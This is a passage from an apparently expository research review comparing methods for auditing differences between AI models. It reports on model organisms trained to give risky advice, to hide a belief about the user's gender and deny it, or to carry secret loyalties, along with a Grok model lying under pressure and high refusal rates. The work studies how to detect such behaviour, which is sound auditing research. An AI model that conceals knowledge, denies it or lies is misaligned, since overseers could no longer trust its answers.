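| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% |

By this measure Grok 4 is more cautious than GPT-5 and less cautious than Claude Opus 4.1. Jiang and colleagues included all three models in their comparison, where Grok 4 led Claude Opus 4.1 by at least 20 points on disclaimers. So Grok 4 adds more disclaimers than Claude Opus 4.1 but less often holds back an answer it doesn't know. The tests use different prompts and instructions, which limits the comparison, but a generally cautious model ought to show its caution in both.

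In OpenAI's hallucination tests, Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models were aware of their uncertainty, but noted that the refusals also made them less useful.

The evidence on refusals comes mainly from the developer, xAI. According to its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 had an answer rate of 0.00 on thousands of requests, in six languages, that showed clear criminal intent. On a test of harmful tasks for agents, which take actions such as calling software tools, the rate was 0.14. xAI reports no figures for rival models on these tests, so the results can't show that Grok 4 refuses more than others. Under the policy behind these tests, Grok 4 is also meant to decline only when the intent to cause serious harm is clear, because a question about a dangerous subject may come from curiosity.

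The refusals also depend partly on the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. xAI reports that Grok 4 answered far fewer harmful requests when this prompt included the company's refusal policy. The policy may not have been there when the model was released in July 2025 (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Fortune, 2025). A critical blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, says xAI added instructions against misuse in late August. People who tested refusals in July may therefore have seen different behaviour from those who tested Grok 4 later.

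Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, found that Grok gave users access to adult content with few restrictions unless they turned on a special mode for children. It also described Grok's handling of mental health as dangerous and likely to reinforce harmful thinking. The assessment covered the whole product in January 2026, including image generation and an account on the social network X, so not all of its findings concern Grok 4's text answers. They would still be hard to reconcile with a claim that Grok is careful in general.

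A model that adds more disclaimers is not necessarily more candid about what it knows. In a test that puts models under pressure to lie, xAI found that Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of questions, even though xAI had instructed it to be honest.

It is therefore safest to say only that, on these 1,000 prompts, Grok 4 was far more likely than the other models to end by inviting the user to correct it or tell it more, and somewhat more likely to qualify what it said. A simple follow-up would be to delete the final paragraph of every answer and run the judge again. If most of the difference disappeared, it would lie mainly in how the models end their answers.

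### A result about a 2025 model

Grok 4 has had several successors. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) dates from September 2025, two months after Grok 4's release, and Grok 4.1 followed in November. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since begun a new model family with Grok 4.5, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) dates from August 2026.

xAI targeted at least one kind of caution, refusing requests, when it trained later models. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes training the model on examples of good responses to both harmless and harmful requests. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training the next version on examples that reason about the refusal policy, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The aim was for the model to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law, but not those that were merely sensitive or controversial.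 Changes like these could also affect how often a model adds disclaimers or invites corrections, but the refusal rates don't show whether they did.

Nobody appears to have published the same comparison with a later Grok. SpaceXAI's own tests don't fill the gap, because the behaviour section of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* covers bias, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not clarification. A new comparison would also need newer models from other developers, because Grok 4's habit could stop being distinctive if those models came to share it, even if Grok didn't change.

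### Tables, garbled symbols and cheerful openings

The results for the other two target models are easier to interpret, mainly because they don't involve claims about character. Anyone can check a finding about tables, for example, by looking at the responses, without deciding what the model meant by them. GPT-OSS-120B presented information in tables more often than any rival, by 38.1 points over Qwen3-235B thinking. It also used more mathematical symbols, Greek letters and similar notation, by 13.4 points over the same rival. It put a direct answer or summary first, often under a heading such as "Short answer", slightly more often than DeepSeek R1, by 2.6 points.

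The judge also found garbled characters much more often in GPT-OSS-120B's responses than in those of Qwen3-235B thinking, by 35.4 points. This may well be a fault in how software handled the text. The example in the hypothesis looks like a damaged form of the code 00e2, which stands for the letter "â". Computers commonly store curly quotation marks, long dashes and some special hyphens as three bytes, the first of which is E2. If a program reads those bytes one at a time using an older character table, each mark becomes "â" followed by two other characters.

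If this is what happened, the models may still differ in how they write. GPT-OSS-120B might use more curly quotation marks and special hyphens, in which case the same faulty program would damage more of its answers. Or the fault may have affected only the file with its responses. Inspecting the original bytes would show which explanation is right. The 35.4 points would not show a tendency to write nonsense in either case. The finding is still useful, because researchers would want to repair the text before drawing conclusions from it, and they might not have thought to check it for damage.

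The largest difference was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which began its responses by cheerfully agreeing to help ("Of course!", "Certainly!") 50.9 points more often than the next-highest model, the version of Qwen3-235B that doesn't write out its reasoning. The only other valid hypothesis for Gemini was that it sometimes agrees insincerely or sarcastically, particularly when playing a character. It did so 1.2 points more often than Grok 4, a difference that could well be due to sampling error.

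Gemini 2.5 Pro's "Of course!" is most naturally read as a favourite way to begin an answer. Few people would take it as evidence that the model is more eager to help than others, willing to accept tasks they decline or to work harder. Grok 4's offers of help, which come at the end of its answers, are just as formulaic and should be interpreted the same way.

Jiang and colleagues also compared two older, smaller models, Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-Next. LLaVA-Next can process images as well as text, and its developers made its language component by training Vicuna-7B further. On 1,000 chat prompts, LLaVA-Next appealed to common or collective knowledge 15.9 points more often than Vicuna and was dismissive or sarcastic 5.1 points more often. The differences in disclaimers and in strings of non-standard characters were only 1.4 and 1.3 points.

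Here too, the summary in the main text differs from the appendix. It reports "nonsensical artifacts", such as a stray "everybody" or "nobody", and doesn't mention appeals to common knowledge. The difference it gives, 8.6 points, matches none of the four figures in the appendix. In the example, a user asks for sexual talk and LLaVA-Next declines, then adds that nobody likes a dirty talker. This could be sarcasm or an appeal to what everyone supposedly thinks, or further training may have made the model insert "nobody" where it doesn't belong.

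A model that appeals to consensus might mislead people about what others believe, whereas one that inserts stray words has a defect in its writing. A judge looking for appeals to common knowledge may say yes in both cases, because a sentence starting with "nobody" sounds like a claim about everyone. To tell the two apart, a researcher could check whether the words fit the surrounding sentences and whether the claims they introduce are relevant to the question.

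### Five generations of OpenAI models

The method can also track changes across successive models. Jiang and colleagues collected responses to 1,000 chat prompts from five OpenAI models, in order of release: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They kept only the features whose frequency rose with each release, ranked them by the difference in frequency between GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and relabelled the top 50. They formed four hypotheses from the new labels and had the judge measure how often each property occurred in each model's responses.

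Three of the hypotheses are that newer models use more hyphenated technical terms, use more list-like layouts, and give more nuanced explanations with each generation, including trade-offs, conditions or criticisms. The fourth is that, starting with GPT-4.1, the models offer follow-ups tailored to the user, such as exploring a particular detail further. This may be why GPT-5 came closest to Grok 4 in both offers of help and requests for context. Such offers keep the conversation going and are not especially cautious.

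A rise at every step is weak evidence of a trend when there are so many features. Five different numbers can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and only one of these rises throughout. If the frequencies of all 65,536 features were unrelated to the order of release, about 546 of them would still rise at every step by chance. In practice, fewer would, because many features rarely fire and would tie.

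Ranking features by the difference between the oldest and newest model removes most of those that rose by chance, because their differences are usually small. But it does little to show that the change was gradual. If GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest frequency and GPT-5 the highest, the three models in between will fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The evidence for a trend therefore comes mainly from the judge's counts for all five models. If the newer models wrote longer answers, though, that could explain part of the increase in nuance.

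The relabelling step introduces another problem. For each feature, the researchers showed the labelling model twenty GPT-5 responses on which it fired and twenty GPT-3.5 Turbo responses on which it did not. The two sets therefore differed in which model wrote them as well as in whether the feature fired. The labelling model could have described another difference between the models, such as GPT-5's greater tendency to discuss trade-offs, instead of what the feature responded to. The judge would still confirm that label, because it would correctly describe how the models differ even though it was wrong about the feature.

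#### Role-play and talking objects

The researchers also looked for behaviour that had become more common only in response to certain kinds of prompt. They searched for pairs consisting of a feature of the prompt and a feature of the response, and measured how strongly the two went together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

P(i) is the share of prompts with feature i, P(j) is the share of responses with feature j, and P(i, j) is the share of exchanges with both. If i occurs in 5% of prompts and j in 10% of responses, and the two are independent, they will occur together in 0.5% of exchanges, and the NPMI is zero. If they occur together in 4%, the NPMI is log 8 / log 25, or about 0.65. The NPMI reaches its maximum of 1 when neither feature occurs without the other.

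Jiang and colleagues kept pairs whose NPMI rose with every model and exceeded 0.5, and whose features each occurred in more than 1% of the texts. About 70 pairs remained, and they picked one largely because it interested them. Its prompt feature concerned staying in character during role-play. Its response feature was first labelled as poetic descriptions of natural phenomena, then relabelled as describing objects and settings as if they could act. They hypothesised that newer models do this more than older ones when a user asks them to play a character.

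A pair chosen from billions of possible pairs could easily be a coincidence, so the researchers tested it on new prompts. GPT-4o wrote 185 role-play requests, all five models answered them, and the judge checked the answers for personified objects. The newer models personified objects more, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. The researchers had predicted this order before collecting the answers, and a random order would match their prediction only once in 120 tries.

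The test shows less clearly when the behaviour occurs. The researchers asked GPT-4o for prompts that encourage immersive storytelling, first-person narrative and an authentic character voice, and such prompts encourage literary prose from any model that can write it. GPT-5 might personify objects just as often in an ordinary short story. To show that role-play matters, the researchers would need to ask the same models to write fiction without playing a character, and to play a character who speaks plainly, such as an accountant explaining a tax return.

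## Tests in which the true difference is known

There is no complete list of the ways Grok 4 differs from rival models. When a judge confirms that it invites further questions more often than they do, we learn that this difference exists, but not how many others the method overlooked. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that they only score the hypotheses a method produces, so a method could report ten trivial differences, miss a dangerous one and still get a perfect score. To find out what a method misses, researchers have to plant a difference themselves and check whether the method finds it.

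### Rewritten answers and film genres

Jiang and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on text. In the first, they had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, such as casual or friendly, and compared each rewritten set with the originals. In the second, they took film descriptions labelled by genre and compared those in each genre with 500 random ones from outside it. If the method works, the features with the largest frequency differences should correspond to the tone or the genre.

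GPT-5 compared the labels of the top five features with the true difference and gave 1 if they meant the same, 0.5 if they were related and 0 if they were unrelated. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-5 the two sets of texts, asked it to describe the main difference in one sentence, and scored that sentence the same way.

| Planted difference | SAE | GPT-5 reading the texts |
|---|---|---|
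| Tone | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Film genre | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The two methods did about equally well on tones. There were only 13 tones, so moving one from "related" to "same" changes the average by about 0.04, which is more than the gap between the methods. GPT-5 did clearly better on genres, possibly because the SAE learned its features from chatbot conversations, in which film plots are presumably a minor topic.

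The scores are rough. An average of 0.8 doesn't mean that the method identified four tones in five, because half marks are easy to get. One worked example in the scoring instructions counts "Korean" and "archaic and poetic diction" as related. The instructions also tell GPT-5 to use the closest match when it receives several items, so the SAE may have been scored on the best of five answers, while GPT-5 had only one. On the other hand, GPT-5 was marking its own sentences and may have favoured its own wording.

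The individual results are more informative. For the casual tone, the feature with the largest difference had a label about casual slang and informal speech, which clearly matched. For the "organized" tone, the top feature concerned transitions between questions and answers in educational material, and it scored 0.5 out of 1. But the instruction for this tone told the model to lay out its responses as a list of frequently asked questions, so the feature described the texts more exactly than the word "organized" does.

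The method did not identify the "imaginative" tone. The top feature's label described groups of people gathering to share stories, especially in mysterious settings. The feature may have been responding to the storytelling, since the instruction was to include elements of fantasy or science fiction, but a reader would not guess the tone from that label.

In the "organized" case, the SAE found what the model had done. "Organized" was the researchers' interpretation of that behaviour, just as "caution" was an interpretation of Grok 4's closing invitations.

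These tone instructions come from the same paper's second description of the data, which conflicts with its first. In this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote new answers to 500 prompts under 14 different tone instructions, and GPT-4o did no rewriting. The discrepancy affects how hard the test was, because rewriting an answer changes little besides its tone, whereas new answers can also differ in content. One of the 14 tones is "safety-conscious", which required the model to consider risks, warn users in advance and refuse dangerous questions. This tone is the closest thing to caution in any of these tests, but the averages don't show how well the method did on it.

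Both text tests cover only the first half of the procedure. Jiang and colleagues scored the existing feature labels without having Gemini relabel the features or combine them into hypotheses. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the final hypotheses would be right.

The tones were also easier to find because every rewritten answer had the planted property. Jiang and colleagues planted a rarer target to test their search for pairs of features that occur together, the method behind the role-play finding. They hid ten texts with an odd combination of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and the search's candidates included pairs that matched the combination. In a collection of 10,000 texts, they raised the planted share from 0.1% to 1% and found that more of the candidate pairs became relevant. However, they identified the relevant pairs using keywords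 such as "slavic" and "emoji". An analyst who didn't know what was hidden would have had to notice those pairs among many others.

### A model trained to give risky advice

A model organism, which is a model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour, is a harder and more realistic test than rewritten text. The behaviour may appear on only some prompts. Kempf and colleagues' first model organism was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, further trained on risky financial advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated topics. The researchers compared the trained model with the original on ordinary WildChat prompts, which they hadn't chosen with finance in mind.

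They used the SAE method and a direct-reading baseline, in which a language model notes the differences between each pair of responses and then summarises the recurring ones. Both methods found the harmful advice but described it differently. The last column shows how many times the judge picked the trained model and how many times it picked the original across the 500 test prompts. These counts were calculated from the published percentages.

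| Method | What the trained model does more | Accuracy | Frequency | Verdicts for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 17 and 0 |
| SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as a simplified or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 83 and 3 |
| SAE | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful or unethical acts | 91.1% | 9.0% | 41 and 4 |
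| SAE | Uses more pronouns that refer back to earlier subjects, and promotes aggressive or rapid-growth strategies, often in business | 82.4% | 3.4% | 14 and 3 |

The judge found that the SAE's best hypothesis applied to five times as many prompts as the direct one, but the SAE's hypothesis is worded more loosely. Advice that goes against common practice, or that offers a simple answer too confidently, can satisfy it without endangering anyone. The direct hypothesis makes a more serious claim, so the difference doesn't show that the SAE found five times as much harmful advice.

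The other two SAE hypotheses each mix grammar with content. A safety team would care about encouragement of harmful acts but would have no use for the count of connecting words. The last hypothesis also mentions pronouns, but it comes closest to what the researchers had planted. Aggressive growth strategies, often in business or finance, resemble risky financial advice more than "harmful advice" does, so this hypothesis might have led an investigator to the training data. It rests on 17 prompts, three of which contradicted it.

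This was also the pair whose average response shrank from 495.8 tokens to 68.1, a change that only the direct method reported. Its hypothesis had 94.2% accuracy and 82.6% frequency, so this was one of the most obvious differences between the two models. The change affects how we read the SAE's main hypothesis, because a 68-token reply has little room for conditions or alternatives and will often look simplified and overconfident, even if the model is no more reckless than before. An analyst with only the SAE's results would have had no reason to check whether shorter replies explained that impression.

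Only the direct method also detected that the trained model made up facts more often, though with a lower accuracy of 71.3%. Neither the shorter outputs nor the made-up facts were the planted behaviour, so both were presumably side effects of the training. The difference in length, at least, is easy to confirm by counting tokens.

Success on this organism depended partly on how widely the bad advice had spread to unrelated topics. *Activation Oracles* (2025), a study of a different way to interpret models, describes six organisms trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or enthusiasm for extreme sports. Half of the training data for each was ordinary chat. Only one of the six, another Qwen model trained on the financial advice, misbehaved significantly on unrelated questions, at a rate of 18%. If Kempf and colleagues had used one of the other five, either method might have had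 very little harmful advice to find in ordinary conversations.

### A model that assumes its user is a woman

Both methods failed on the second organism. Its design comes from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted models that act on a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suit a user of one gender. The training data never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it. They used further examples to teach the model to deny knowing the gender, and added ten times as much unrelated chat to keep its behaviour otherwise normal.

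The training worked. Cywiński and colleagues tested the model on questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender, and it did about as well as an untrained model that had been told the gender. They also warned that the secret would be hard to detect in the model's ordinary responses, because an answer that suits a woman usually looks like a perfectly good answer.

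Kempf and colleagues compared the female version with the original Gemma on 1,000 WildChat prompts. Neither method produced a hypothesis about gender. What they produced was a description of a worse model:

| Method | Difference reported | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Trained model is shorter and less detailed | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Direct reading | Trained model repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
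| Direct reading | Trained model states false or invented information confidently | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| SAE | Trained model gives shorter answers, followed at once by the marker that ends a message | 96.3% | 32.7% |
| SAE | Trained model is repetitive, nonsensical or too wordy | 88.6% | 7.0% |
| SAE | Original explains complex ideas in a more structured way | 97.9% | 86.8% |

These differences are real, and most of them held up very well on new prompts. Someone without the answer key would have had no reason to look further. The test on held-out prompts can confirm that a reported difference exists, but it can't show that a more important one is missing.

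This time the SAE method detected the shorter responses, apparently through a feature connected with the end of a message. The researchers capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and a response cut off by the cap has no end marker. If the original model reached the cap more often, the marker would have been more common in the trained model's responses. This could explain why the method detected shortness here but missed a larger change in Qwen, though the detection would then be an accident of the cap.

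#### Why neither method found it

The methods may have failed because they overlooked signs of the trained model's assumption in its responses, or because the responses contained hardly any. Kempf and colleagues first ruled out a fault in the model itself. When asked what to wear to a wedding, for example, it did assume that the user was a woman.

They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 for how likely each was to bring out the assumption. To score well, a prompt had to leave the user's gender open and invite an answer that would change noticeably if the user were a woman. For each of the 57 prompts that scored 4 or more, the researchers drew 200 new responses from each model, 22,800 in all, and two judge models decided whether each response assumed a female user.

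Both judges put the overall rate below 7% for both models, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. If anything, the original model made the assumption slightly more often. The judges disagreed about which model made it more often on the English prompts, and their judgments were inconsistent in other ways too, so small differences in these rates mean little.

In a larger follow-up, the researchers selected 513 prompts with the top rating of 5 from 19,855 WildChat prompts and repeated the comparison with one of the judges. They again found no significant difference, and the rates for individual prompts clustered near zero for both models. This supports the second explanation. The methods could not have reported the assumption because it barely appeared in the text.

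One prompt asks for an article on staying safe in Morocco, for the user's own travel guide. The trained model assumed the user was female in about 30% of its responses to this prompt. One response advises the reader, "as a woman", to be careful about dress and about going out at night, while another gives much the same advice to everybody. The rates may have been so low because the model had learned its assumption from people asking about themselves, whereas a guidebook article addresses strangers, even when its topic touches on gender.

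### What silence means

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the prompts. Let s be the share of prompts on which a behaviour can appear at all, and let p_T and p_C be the rates at which the target and comparison models show it on those prompts. If neither model shows it elsewhere, the difference over the whole set is

D = s × (p_T − p_C)

In the Gemma test, s was about 0.057, so the trained model would have had to lead by 53 points on the suitable prompts to produce an overall difference of 3 points, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues use for features. Even if the original model had never made the assumption, the overall difference at the rates the judges found would have been under 0.4 points, too small to stand out beside a large change in length.

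On questions about clothes, health or relationships, s would be close to 1, and the same model might stand out clearly. Kempf and colleagues think that a set of prompts chosen for the purpose might let either method detect the assumption. But choosing prompts about gender requires suspecting that gender matters, and SAEs were attractive because they could help people who had no particular suspicion.

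Some behaviours are much less sensitive to the choice of prompts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, planted 36 personas in a Gemini model by adding an instruction before each prompt. Their method uses no SAE. A language model reads 20 pairs of responses to prompts on one theme and proposes a difference, and another model tests the proposal on new responses. For each persona, they used 35 themes written to test other personas. In every run, at least one of these themes led to a correct description, and on average 65% did.

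A persona that affects nearly every answer will show up on almost any set of prompts, whereas the assumption about gender appears only when gender is relevant to the answer. Asking for clarification should likewise appear only on ambiguous requests. With a general set of chat prompts, researchers are far more likely to see a habit such as offering more help at the end of every answer. This may be one reason why comparisons of released models report so many habits of phrasing and layout.

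Pope and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and whether they found a difference depended on the prompts. On prompts about values and personality, none of the 135 proposed differences passed the statistical test. On prompts that ask a model to complete a statement about a person or thing, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, and these indicated that the retrained model's completions were slightly vaguer and less accurate.

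Pope and colleagues see the zero as good news, because it shows that the method doesn't find differences when there are none to see. That's a fair reading, and the property is useful. But the zero applies only to personality prompts, so it would have been a mistake to report that forgetting Harry Potter had no side effects.

Even on suitable prompts, a comparison that collects only final answers will miss behaviour that appears only in the model's reasoning. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a newer organism with the same kind of secret, built on Qwen 3.6 27B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Asked whether it believes the user is male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows she is female and should deny this, then denies it in its answer. In tests on unfamiliar prompts, the researchers recorded separately whether the assumption appeared in the answer or in the reasoning.

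A comparison that reports nothing about a behaviour therefore suggests only that the behaviour probably didn't produce a large difference in the text on prompts like these, provided that the SAE has features for it. To measure how large a difference the method could have missed, researchers could insert a known behaviour into 1%, 5% and 20% of one model's responses and see at what point the method reports it. Jiang and colleagues varied the planted share in this way for pairs of features, and the same test could be used for differences between models.

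### How realistic the planted differences are

Rewritten tones are probably easier to detect than most differences between released models, because the tone runs through every answer, the rest of the text stays much the same, and there is only one difference to find. The personas were also an easy case. Pope and colleagues chose 36 concrete ones from 135 categories because not all of the categories show reliably in free text. Two models from different companies differ in length, layout, knowledge and manner at once, so a modest difference in caution could end up far down the list.

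Narrow training may also leave unusually clear signs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that researchers can tell what such training was about from traces in the model's activations, probably because the training examples all resemble one another. Mixing in unrelated data greatly weakens the traces. This finding doesn't apply directly to an SAE attached to a separate reader model, which never receives the organism's activations. But narrow training may also leave unusually clear signs in the text, since both organisms that Kempf and colleagues tested had become much terser than the original models.

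Their results are consistent with this. For the two organisms, the hypotheses averaged above 87% accuracy with either method. When they compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, average accuracy fell to 72.3% for the SAE and 63.4% for direct reading. Differences between two releases of a real model were therefore harder to attribute to the correct release. However, these averages include the side effects of training and don't measure how well the methods find a planted behaviour.

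In other respects, organisms may be harder tests than real comparisons. An organism shares nearly all its training with the model it came from, and its designers may have taught it to conceal the behaviour that the test is meant to find. Developers who train their models separately have no reason to hide a habit like Grok 4's closing invitations, so finding such habits is weak evidence that the method would find a concealed behaviour.

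How researchers plant a behaviour also affects the result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. Behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them from invented documents than in those that had learned them from example conversations, and stronger training against confessing made detection harder. Tests with only one model per behaviour, such as the Qwen and Gemma tests, can't separate how hard a behaviour is to detect from the effects of the training recipe.

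The most effective tools in that study had other models write diverse prompts for the suspect model. This can partly avoid the problem with the Gemma test, because a varied set of prompts can include questions about weddings and health even if nobody has guessed that the secret is gender. However, Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent that could keep investigating, rather than a single comparison over a fixed set of answers.

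None of these tests used a model deliberately made cautious about ambiguous requests, the trait in dispute for Grok 4. Researchers could train one model to ask a question only when a request is unclear, and another to end every answer with an invitation to clarify. If the SAE method described both models the same way, its findings about Grok 4 would not be evidence that Grok 4 is cautious.

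## Trials against language models that read the responses directly

A language model can compare two sets of responses directly, and in most of the tests with a planted difference it did about as well as an SAE. An SAE is therefore worth using only if it finds more or costs less. Jiang and colleagues concluded that it does both. Two months later, Kempf and colleagues built a better direct-reading baseline and concluded that the two methods perform about equally well.

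### How a language model looks for differences

Both studies adapted their baselines from the system in *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024). A "vibe" is an axis on which two texts can differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads five prompts at a time, with both models' responses, and proposes axes. The system keeps the axes proposed most often. Two cheaper models then score every pair of responses on every axis, giving 1 if model A is higher, −1 if model B is, and 0 if they are level or the axis doesn't apply.

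Dunlap and colleagues discard an axis if its average score is below 0.05, or if the two judges agree little more often than they would by chance. The average equals the combined score f(h) × (2acc(h) − 1), so their threshold of 5 points can be compared directly with the 1 point that Jiang and colleagues use.

The system then repeats the search. A simple classifier uses the scores to guess which model wrote which response, and GPT-4o looks for new axes in the pairs that the classifier got wrong. In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the classifier was right 68.7% of the time after one round and 80.3% after three. A generic list of ten common axes written by GPT-4o reached 72.1%, so the system needed more than one round to do better than the generic list.

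Jiang and colleagues built baselines that use only the discovery step but apply it to many more prompts. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the target's response alongside those of all the comparison models and lists the differences. A summarising baseline condenses these lists in batches of 100 prompts, then reduces the results to at most ten hypotheses. A clustering baseline embeds each difference, sorts the embeddings into ten groups and has Gemini label each group from the five differences nearest its centre.

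Fixing the number of groups at ten forces unrelated observations into the same group. One label for LLaVA-Next describes a response that is either more complete and explanatory than other models' or much less helpful and complete. Almost any response fits one of these two descriptions, yet the hypothesis passed the judge's check with a difference of 1.5 points. The group probably contained opposite observations, since Gemini had listed both what only the target model did and what only the other models did.

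Kempf and colleagues changed the clustering to deal with this. Before embedding the differences, they replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same group. They cluster with HDBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of groups in advance. After Gemini has summarised a group as one hypothesis, they look up which model each observation originally named. They apply the hypothesis to the model named in the majority of observations, and drop the group if that majority is smaller than 65%.

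The 65% rule is stricter for larger groups. If the two models don't differ in verbosity and each observation is equally likely to name either one, a group of 20 observations will reach 65% about one time in four, and a group of 100 about once in 300 times. Small groups can therefore pass by luck, and the researchers rely on the judge to remove those that do.

### Bigger differences, but not more of them

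Jiang and colleagues report that the SAE's hypotheses had larger differences on average. When they compared many models, a higher share of the SAE's hypotheses passed the 1-point check, and together its hypotheses had wider coverage, which is the share of prompts where at least one hypothesis was true of only the target's response. When they compared just two sets of responses, the share that passed was similar for all methods, and the SAE's coverage was similar or slightly worse.

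The published lists of hypotheses that passed give more detail. Each cell in this table shows the number of hypotheses and, in brackets, their average difference in points.

| Target | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 4 (32.9) | 3 (10.7) | 5 (14.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 (22.4) | 5 (7.1) | 5 (16.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 (26.1) | 1 (7.6) | 1 (13.1) |
| LLaVA-Next, against Vicuna | 4 (5.9) | 6 (3.7) | 4 (3.3) |

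Across the three comparisons with nine rivals, the SAE produced ten confirmed hypotheses, the summarising baseline nine and the clustering baseline eleven. The SAE therefore had a higher pass rate than the clustering baseline but fewer confirmed hypotheses. For Grok 4, half of the clustering baseline's hypotheses passed if each of its ten groups became a hypothesis. The SAE had four confirmed, so its pass rate could only have been higher if it proposed seven or fewer. Its list was shorter but contained fewer false leads, which is useful to someone who has to check them.

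The averages are hard to interpret for Grok 4 because a method can raise its average over hypotheses by repeating its best finding. The SAE and the clustering baseline both found that Grok 4 ends by inviting further interaction or clarification, with differences over GPT-5 of 46.3 and 46.1 points respectively. The SAE's average is higher mainly because its list also contains a request for context, at 45.6 points, which may describe the same closing lines. The clustering baseline lists the habit once, followed by smaller differences such as Grok 4's comments on its own creative process, at 2.7 points.

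The SAE has a clearer advantage with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its hypothesis about openings such as "Of course!" and "Certainly!" had a difference of 50.9 points. The clustering baseline described conversational, engaging and often reassuring or appreciative opening remarks, and its difference was only 13.1 points. Both probably started from the same sentences, but many models' openings could be called engaging, so the looser wording hid most of the difference. The summarising baseline's list doesn't mention openings at all.

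The results were similar for GPT-OSS-120B's frequent use of tables. The SAE's hypothesis describes only tables and had a difference of 38.1 points, while the clustering baseline's hypothesis had a difference of 34.6. The summarising baseline's hypothesis combined tables with numbered sections and clear headings, which other models also use, and had a difference of 7.7.

For GPT-OSS-120B, each method also missed things the other found. Only the SAE detected the garbled characters. Both baselines found that the model adds short summaries under headings such as "TL;DR", a difference of nearly 17 points. They also found that it refuses requests curtly, often without explanation, a difference of 3.5 points in one baseline and 2.6 in the other. None of the SAE's confirmed hypotheses for this model concerns refusals. A safety team would probably care more about the refusals than the tables, although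 the tables count ten times as much in the average.

Coverage has the same bias towards common habits. A hypothesis about a phrase that opens half of all responses raises coverage far more than one about dangerous advice given in response to a few prompts.

The judge may have put direct reading at a further disadvantage, because it sees each response on its own, without the prompt. According to the summarising baseline, LLaVA-Next makes more factual errors than Vicuna (2.3 points) and its reasoning is more often flawed, including by misinterpreting the problem (5.3 points). A judge can recognise a table or an "Of course!" without the prompt, but it can hardly tell whether a response has misinterpreted the problem. Jiang and colleagues observe that the SAE tends to find granular properties, while the baselines tend to find higher-level ones like flawed reasoning. Their check is better suited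 to granular properties, which may explain part of the SAE's lead.

### What each method costs

Jiang and colleagues measured cost as the number of tokens that language models processed to produce the hypotheses:

| Comparison | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten current models, three targets | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
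| One model under different system prompts | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The SAE is about seven to eight times cheaper in the first row and about twice as cheap in the others. Most of the extra saving comes from reuse, because once the reader model has processed a response, the researchers can store the features that fired and use them in any number of comparisons. Changing the target from Grok 4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro only requires a new subtraction. Direct reading has to start again, because Gemini had read the responses to find what set Grok 4 apart.

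With m models, t targets and N prompts, the reader model processes mN responses, while direct reading processes tmN. Here, the reader model processes 10,000 responses and direct reading processes 30,000. If all ten models were targets, direct reading would process 100,000, while the reader model would still process 10,000. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the long lists of differences that Gemini writes for every prompt, whereas the SAE method needs only a few hundred feature descriptions.

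These counts leave out the judge, which can use more tokens than everything else. Reading all ten models' responses once took Llama 2.4 million tokens. Testing one hypothesis on all of them means reading them again, so testing ten hypotheses for a single target takes about 24 million tokens, before counting the judge's instructions and reasoning. Both methods need this step, so when the findings are checked properly, the proportion of tokens saved is much smaller than the table suggests. Dunlap and colleagues also identify validation as the resource-intensive part of their system. Kempf and colleagues reduce the number of tokens by giving their judge up to ten hypotheses at once, so it reads each pair of responses once instead of up to ten times. They don't report token counts for their two methods.

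### A better baseline

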